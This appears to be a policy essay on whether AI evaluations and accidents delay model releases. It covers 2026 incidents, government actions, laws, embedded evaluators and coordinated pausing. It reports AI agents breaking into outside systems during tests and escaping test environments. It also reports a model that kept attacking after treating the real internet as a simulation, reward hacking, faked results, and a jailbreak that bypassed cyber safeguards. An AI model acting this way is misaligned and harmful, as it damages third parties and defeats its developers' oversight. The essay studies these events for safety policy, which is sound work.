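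OpenAI's disclosure in July also led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cyber tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

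Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal tests, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting publicly that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. That statement is consistent with the pauses if Anthropic meant only that its overall pace was safe, but outsiders who heard it would not have guessed that some of the company's work had stopped that month.

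| Incident | What the developer stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed fairly quickly, others much later |
| The same, together with early test results for Astra | Reinforcement learning of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The same, together with early test results for Astra | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
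| OpenAI agent reaches a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Claude models break into outside systems | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Resumed by 31 August |
| The same | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some |

Not every developer is known to have stopped work after an accident. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU does not mention any pause in Google's work.

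The Hugging Face break-in also changed what at least one chief executive said in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave it as one of two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at these figures.

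The break-in may also have made Amodei more willing to delay Anthropic's next pretraining run in November, but only indirectly, since he said no incident had prompted that decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had by then found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### Does it take real harm?

None of the three staged demonstrations is known to have delayed a release, but the incidents stopped a lot of training and testing. Even so, the record doesn't show that developers act only after they have harmed someone else.

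Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of what it could do in tests, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The exploits it built against real browsers were a demonstration as well as a measurement, so on a generous definition a demonstration has changed a release. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests. In both cases, though, the developer found the problem itself and had the technical knowledge to understand it. No demonstration by an independent group has clearly moved a release date.

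Anthropic also changed its training in response to some findings without any known accident. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, including notes the model had begun to write to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That month it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features, partly because Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. At the time, Anthropic didn't know that its models had broken into anyone's systems.

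The September pause is also hard to explain by harm, since nobody outside OpenAI seems to have suffered any. The incident mattered because OpenAI's safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not access the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the model had accessed the internet, OpenAI could no longer rely on that safety case. When a company writes down its assumptions, its safety staff can point to any that turn out to be false, even if the consequences are trivial.

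The type of finding seems to have affected what developers held back. When tests showed that a model was good at hacking, developers mainly restricted what the public could use. Accidents showed that they couldn't contain or monitor their models during their own work, so they stopped some of that work. This was reasonable, because delaying a public launch doesn't stop an agent from escaping during training. A training pause after an accident is therefore not good evidence that accidents delay releases. The launch of GPT-6 Astra may be an exception.

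A real accident has some advantages as evidence. Nobody can say that researchers scripted the Hugging Face break-in, and the victim can report it whether or not the developer wants publicity. Even so, Amodei acknowledged that people could easily dismiss it because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. To make it frightening, he had to argue about what more capable agents would do, much as someone presenting a simulation has to argue that it resembles the real world.

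Accidents are also hard to interpret. In July Anthropic described its own accidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran parts of the records with altered evidence. When the evidence against a simulation was clearer, Mythos 5 mentioned possible real harm more often but still continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that Anthropic itself had been wrong to rely so heavily on what the models said they believed.

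The staged re-runs corrected the first reading of the accident, which had itself revealed a situation that nobody had thought to stage. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because the company had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A developer learns more from staged tests and real accidents together than from either alone.

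Researchers could also learn more from accidents if someone collected them systematically. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Researchers could use the 44 cases to identify recurring conditions, such as the impossible tasks and unexpected internet access present in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents. They couldn't estimate how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or how much work the agents did without trouble.

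### Can evidence do the work of advocacy?

Early in 2025 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticised a new AI benchmark because she could see no safety benefit in it. She wrote that no scientific result "will do the advocacy work for us", rejecting an earlier belief that evaluation results would shock lawmakers into action without anyone having to build public agreement first. She argued that someone has to attach recommendations, policies and enforcement to a finding, because most people know too little about advanced AI, and laws and institutions have dealt too little with its risks, for the implications of a finding to be obvious.

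Jim Babcock, a programmer active in AI safety discussions, replied that experts also use evaluations to understand what is happening, so their purpose isn't only advocacy. Others doubted that this understanding was worth much if nobody had a plan for responding to a bad result.

Babcock seems to have been right about decisions inside developers. Anthropic's staff understood why Mythos Preview's exploits mattered without a campaign to explain it, and OpenAI's staff could see what it meant that an agent had reached the internet. They also had the authority to act, or access to people who did. An evaluation can delay a model this way without persuading any politicians.

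Elmore's objection is stronger when the experts don't control the decision or don't want to delay. It also applies to accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face was very vivid evidence, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. A legislature can't tell from a break-in which rule to pass. Amodei evidently thought the break-in needed explaining too, since he followed his description of it with a three-step proposal. Anyone hoping a demonstration will lead to a law should probably put as much effort into the proposed law as into the demonstration.

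### Warnings and marketing

Critics often suspect that developers publicise alarming results to make their products sound powerful. Marcus made this charge about Mythos Preview. Some also suspect that developers issue warnings to protect their market position by frightening the public and slowing competitors. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha calls this a familiar criticism of Amodei's essays but rejects it because she finds him willing to take opposing arguments seriously and admit where he could be wrong. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its favour.

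An essay's tone is weak evidence either way, since a marketing department could write a thoughtful one. The motives can also coexist. Anthropic may have benefited from the attention that Mythos Preview received, and the model could still hack. Whether the danger is real matters more to a release decision than whether the developer benefited from announcing it. But motives do affect how much to trust a claim that nobody else can check, because a warning that the developer would issue whether or not the danger was real is not evidence of danger.

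A finding that embarrasses the developer is less likely to be marketing. A model that finds flaws in every major browser sounds impressive to customers, but it is much harder to see how OpenAI gained by revealing that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company and that it had taken a week to find out. Anthropic also had little to gain from admitting that its first account of its accidents had been too confident. Its experiment with the deliberately misbehaving model deserves more suspicion because it ended with a comparison that favoured Anthropic's own products, though the experiment may be sound.

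Outside checks help more. AISI confirmed Mythos Preview's hacking ability with its own tests, and Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 accident so that others could analyse it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and read over a thousand of its unedited transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

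What the developer gave up also matters. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, but it gave no figures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, so each had reason both to appear careful and to avoid frightening investors. A pause that an outsider could verify, at a time when a rival was gaining customers, would be far more convincing than either company's account of its own sacrifices.

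The best evidence would come from results that the developer didn't choose to publish, or had promised to publish before seeing them. Google's disclosure about Gemini followed a journalist's inquiry, so it is hard to call marketing. Anthropic has said it will set up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it follows those criteria, it will have to publish dull and unflattering results alongside the alarming ones, and readers will be better able to judge how selective its earlier reports were.

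## Can governments and outside evaluators turn a result into a delay?

After the accidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and for how long. An outsider who wants to turn a test result into a delay may need the power to examine a model before its release, to publish the findings, and to stop the release. Outsiders now have a fair amount of power to examine models, some power to publish what they find, and very little power to stop a release.

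AISI tests unreleased models with developers' permission and publishes many of its results, but it cannot forbid a launch. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on developers' cooperation. METR has had early access to several models, but not always the right to publish everything it concluded. Normally, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. In June 2026, however, the US government took one model off the market and delayed another, without using any law written for AI.

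### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news report, gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

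The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. With their method, they got the model to identify certain software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

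If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension removed little danger. But the few minor flaws were only what one group of testers obtained, and officials may have worried about what a skilled attacker could do with the same method. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The test result started the dispute, but it is unclear how much of the government's response it explains.

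The government had also seen the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says that US officials, AISI and others helped it attack them for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The finding that mattered came from Amazon, days after the release. This is the closest any outside demonstration has come to removing a model from the market, though Amazon is not disinterested, since it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

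The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that detects prompts linked to the jailbreak and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but had not changed Fable 5. It said the classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of test cases. The Geek relays a Politico report that Anthropic also agreed to do more to identify risks, to cooperate with the government on releasing new models, and to report malicious activity. The promise to cooperate may matter more than the classifier, because it gives officials some influence over later launches.

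The government's legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from all countries.

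It is also doubtful that prompting a model and reading its answer counts as receiving an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review called this argument weak, because the rules don't treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

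Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, considered the legal framework at least plausible. But export law applies only to foreigners. The order shut the models down worldwide because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that could sort them would have been free to keep selling to Americans.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would approve access customer by customer during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices,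 the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Neither office issues licences, and no legal order seems to have backed the request, so OpenAI could presumably have refused. But it had good reason to think refusing would be risky. Twelve days earlier, the government had forced a rival to switch off its best models after the rival, by Sacks's account, turned down a request.

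The government was worried about the misuse of a sufficiently capable model, mainly in cybersecurity. It doesn't seem to have published any test result for GPT-5.6 to support the request, and it probably had no official threshold to compare a result with. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models should count as "covered frontier models". When Altman spoke to his staff, 22 of those days had passed. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) criticises the Fable 5 order on similar grounds, and quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

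OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 15 days after Altman's announcement. If the model was otherwise ready to launch on 24 June, the delay was about 15 days. It was shorter if OpenAI had planned to launch later, and longer if the talks with officials had already held up the launch. The case is good evidence that a government can change a release by asking, but weak evidence that a dangerous-capability evaluation prompted the request.

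Vetting customers also doesn't prevent harm from a developer's own testing. The government had been checking who could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first serious harm came from an evaluation that OpenAI began the day before the public launch. That evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Sol was one of the models involved.

### What the law allows

Most laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose what they do about risk. Of the European and US laws, the EU's AI Act goes furthest towards letting an authority act on a bad result.

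Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

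But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch. By the time the Commission has found out about the danger, evaluated the model and justified its decision, the public may have been using the model for weeks. The decision also applies only to the EU market. The threat of withdrawal could still make a developer wait, particularly if the developer knows its own test results would support it.

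California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no comparable power. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with an alarming result can disclose it and launch anyway, unless its own framework forbids that. If the developer breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation.

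This makes voluntary frameworks partly enforceable, but the penalty is small. In the earlier invented example, the developer with $1bn at stake would lose $78m by waiting after a positive result, so a $1m fine wouldn't change its decision. The maximum EU fine would exceed $78m for any developer with a turnover above $2.6bn, though a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would impose it.

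Developers also write the frameworks that California enforces. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. A developer can have innocent reasons for keeping them separate, since lawyers prefer narrow promises when the state can punish a breach. Even so, courts may be unable to enforce the promises that matter most for a release.

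New York came closer to blocking releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped this ban and requires disclosures much like California's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 as transparency legislation, and says that Anthropic helped to pass all three.

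The federal government's arrangements are voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the executive order of 2 June an important step. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the resulting testing framework lets companies submit models to the government up to 30 days before release. This gives officials time to see a model and object, and after the Fable 5 order a developer might take an objection seriously even if it had no legal force.

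On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves.

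The accord could still lead a company to delay a launch. A board committee that receives a bad report from an auditor has to make sure someone fixes the problem, and approving a launch before then would be embarrassing. But the company picks the auditor, and the accord does not require the company to wait for the fix.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Can a bad test result block a release? |
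|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand access and evaluate the model | Yes, within the EU, but developers need no approval before launch |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and model reports, incident reports | No, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Similar disclosures from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency duties | No, going by Amodei's description |
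| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary government testing before release | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No |
| US export controls | Immediate licence requirement for foreign access | Possibly, but the legal basis is uncertain |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI then made the same commitment. These evaluators are meant to see the evidence behind a developer's decisions, including decisions about internal deployment, without waiting for a finished model or relying on the developer's summary.

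METR already had some of this access. Its staff could draw on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions, when they assessed the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An embedded team can also find documents it wouldn't have known to ask for.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without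 revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, so Anthropic could still stop the public from learning of a worrying biological result that SecureBio found. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

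Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It is less clear what OpenAI has granted since making its promise. Before the promise, it let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in on its premises, but that was a single incident.

thezvi called the original commitments excellent but thinks they have "not entirely survived contact with reality". In his view the developers are doing good things by letting evaluators in, but protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying, so they are not giving what they promised. Anthropic's own list of exclusions supports him. The architecture, for instance, could matter for safety, because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning where monitors can't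 read it. Still, an evaluator who can see internal test results, incident reports and discussions about a launch will usually learn more from those than from a diagram of the model.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners who watch large banks. He is probably right that they will miss things, but a small team can still deter concealment if the developer can't predict which documents it will read.

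Embedded evaluators can't order a developer to wait. They can delay a release only by finding something that the developer's leaders act on, or that its staff, customers or a government would hold against it. Timing matters a lot because a report published a month after launch can't delay it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff. A developer could go further and promise not to launch until the evaluators had published at least a short opinion. The developer would still make the final decision, but any objections in that opinion would be public before launch.

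### Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing

Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments should be able to stop a release. He compared the most capable models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests found unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected.

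Amodei limited the blocking power to those four risks and wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, his company received the Fable 5 letter. Rozenshtein writes that Amodei presumably did not have in mind a letter without standards, based on disputed facts.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November goes further than the June version, which dealt mainly with deployment and so offered little protection against a model that was dangerous before its release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that risk assessments would cover the training and internal use of models as well as their release. The government could also block training in some circumstances, for example if a model's abilities had passed a set limit without matching progress on safeguards. The new plan also includes embedded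 evaluators and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model for AI research.

Under the November plan, federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones. Developers would remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules. Because testing would be mandatory, a developer could no longer limit its liability by skipping a test.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. Such a law would also need a standard for failure, because requiring developers to take part in a test does not require their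 models to pass it.

### Capture, independence and competence

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei thinks a lot about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Le Pogam's argument that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, today's leading companies would get to write them and shut others out.

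A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would spare most start-ups, which build on other companies' models. It would burden a company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI, and those two would have the most influence over the design of the tests. The Fable 5 case shows that the worry about officials is reasonable, but it happened without Amodei's law. A statute that required published standards, a third-party assessment and a right of appeal would constrain a power the government has already tried to use. It would also make that power easier to use, because the government would not need to stretch export law. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how strong those protections are, and Amodei's June essay only outlined them.

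Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, a good test result wouldn't be enough to permit a release. Amodei rejects even a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

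Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who evaluates them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Even an evaluator that meets this standard has a reason to be lenient if it wants the developer to invite it back. Government licensing wouldn't solve this if developers could pick the most lenient licensed evaluator. A regulator could instead assign evaluators itself and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

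Even an independent tester needs reliable measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) assessed a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's June proposal. It found that the plan covered the overriding of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to create most of these, and Amodei's plan depends on them too. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how difficult a regulator's decision could be, especially if the developer could challenge it in court.

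A regulator's incentives can also distort its decisions. In the invented example, a delay after a negative test result was worth $173m to society and cost $300m, so releasing the model was best. But people blame a regulator more for the disasters it allows than for the useful products it holds up. If it gave the cost of waiting only half its real weight, it would count that cost as $150m and hold back models that had passed. Developers have the opposite bias, so the regulator would usually make the better decision after a positive result, when the delay is worth $4.4bn to society. On these figures, a power to block releases does the most good if the regulator can use it only after a positive result, and does harm if developers have to prove beyond doubt that their models are safe. Anthropic made a related argument about Fable 5, that no advanced model completely resists jailbreaks, so a government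 that withdrew models over every isolated jailbreak would make it very hard to release any advanced model.

A binding federal law would probably have to overcome a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin expects this to be hard at today's level of concern, unless supporters weaken the bill until it does little. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring developers to report incidents to Congress.

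## Can competing developers hold back together?

Congress would struggle to pass a law that made every developer hold back dangerous models. Without such a law, a developer that holds one back may lose customers and its lead to a rival that doesn't.

### Why waiting alone is hard

Suppose two developers each have a new model that scored alarmingly high on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and each must decide whether to hold it back or release it. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer receiving them.

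| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3 for A, 3 for B | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| A releases | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

If developer B holds its model back, developer A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. So both release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

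The dilemma may explain why a well-known appeal failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Some executives also disagreed with the letter, so this can't be the whole explanation. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

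Shared evidence of danger can change the payoffs. Suppose a test convinces both developers that whoever releases alone will probably face lawsuits or cause a disaster, so the payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2. If B holds, A now does better by holding too (3 against 2). But if B releases, A still does better by releasing (1 against 0), so both can still release even though they believe the test. With these numbers, A should hold only if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold.

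Holding back together gets harder with more developers. If a developer has five rivals that decide independently, each with an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is about 33%.

Verification can replace some of the trust. Rivals learn of a public launch the same day, but they can't see a training run. Suppose the original payoffs are monthly, and both developers agree to pause training for a year. A developer that secretly keeps training gets 4 a month until its rival finds out and resumes too, and 1 a month after that. Pausing honestly would give it 36 over the year, so cheating from the start gains it more only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. It always gains by cheating in the final month, though, because its rival has no time left to respond. A pause is therefore easier to sustain if it ends when the developers meet a safety condition rather than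 on a fixed date.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how developers could tie a joint pause to test results. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their own question was what the other developers should do. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
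2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that are already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a third party. They pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards.
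5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Coordinated pausing would require much more than developers have done so far. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff kept using the model, and OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, to the public. The scheme would have required Anthropic to stop training the model, and OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.5 if it counted as a similar model.

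Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar", so a pause could cover one product or most of the industry. They also don't set the threshold for failure. They say it should be very high, because a pause is disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

False alarms are a good reason for a high threshold. In the earlier invented example, the test wrongly flagged 10% of safe models. If five developers each test one safe model, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails, which would force all five to stop. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% reduces that chance to about 10%. Alaga and Schuett also worry that unnecessary pauses would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

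They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What commits developers to pausing | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after developers publish their test results | Nobody, though employees can blow the whistle | A developer can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | The developers themselves, through penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
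| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and tells the others about a failure | The auditor | Developers must trust one organisation with a very expensive decision |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | Passing a law takes time, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require developers to pause, but they see the mutual auditor as a promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, the group that became METR, could do the auditing. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and has tested OpenAI's models, so it is better placed to do the auditing than it was in 2023.

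The auditor also has to seem neutral to every developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. If METR told a competitor to stop training because of its model's results, the competitor would probably bring this up, even though it doesn't show that METR favours Anthropic.

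Developers could also abuse the scheme. The leading company might fake a failed test to trigger a pause and hold back its competitors, or a company that was behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams. A developer might instead train its models to pass the tests, or have one version tested and release another. An auditor could detect a switch by comparing the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions.

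Even if developers keep to a pause, it may achieve less than expected. If they keep improving their methods while they wait, the next model could be a much bigger jump than usual. Some safety work has the same effect, because training a model on human feedback can also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power and data that developers use for safety research during a pause, which would slow some of the work that the pause is supposed to make time for.

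### Would a joint pause be legal?

An agreement between AI developers to pause releases can look to a court much like price fixing. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Two firms make more money if both keep prices high than if they compete, but the law forbids them to agree to do so because their customers would pay more.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead fears that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

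Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each developer decides alone. A contract between developers is much riskier. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, thought that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead considers this easier to defend but not safe, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal requirement to pause would largely solve the problem, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

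Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties might make a pause work, but a plaintiff could also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Companies that wanted to be legally safe would therefore tend to choose a pause without these features, which is the kind most likely to collapse.

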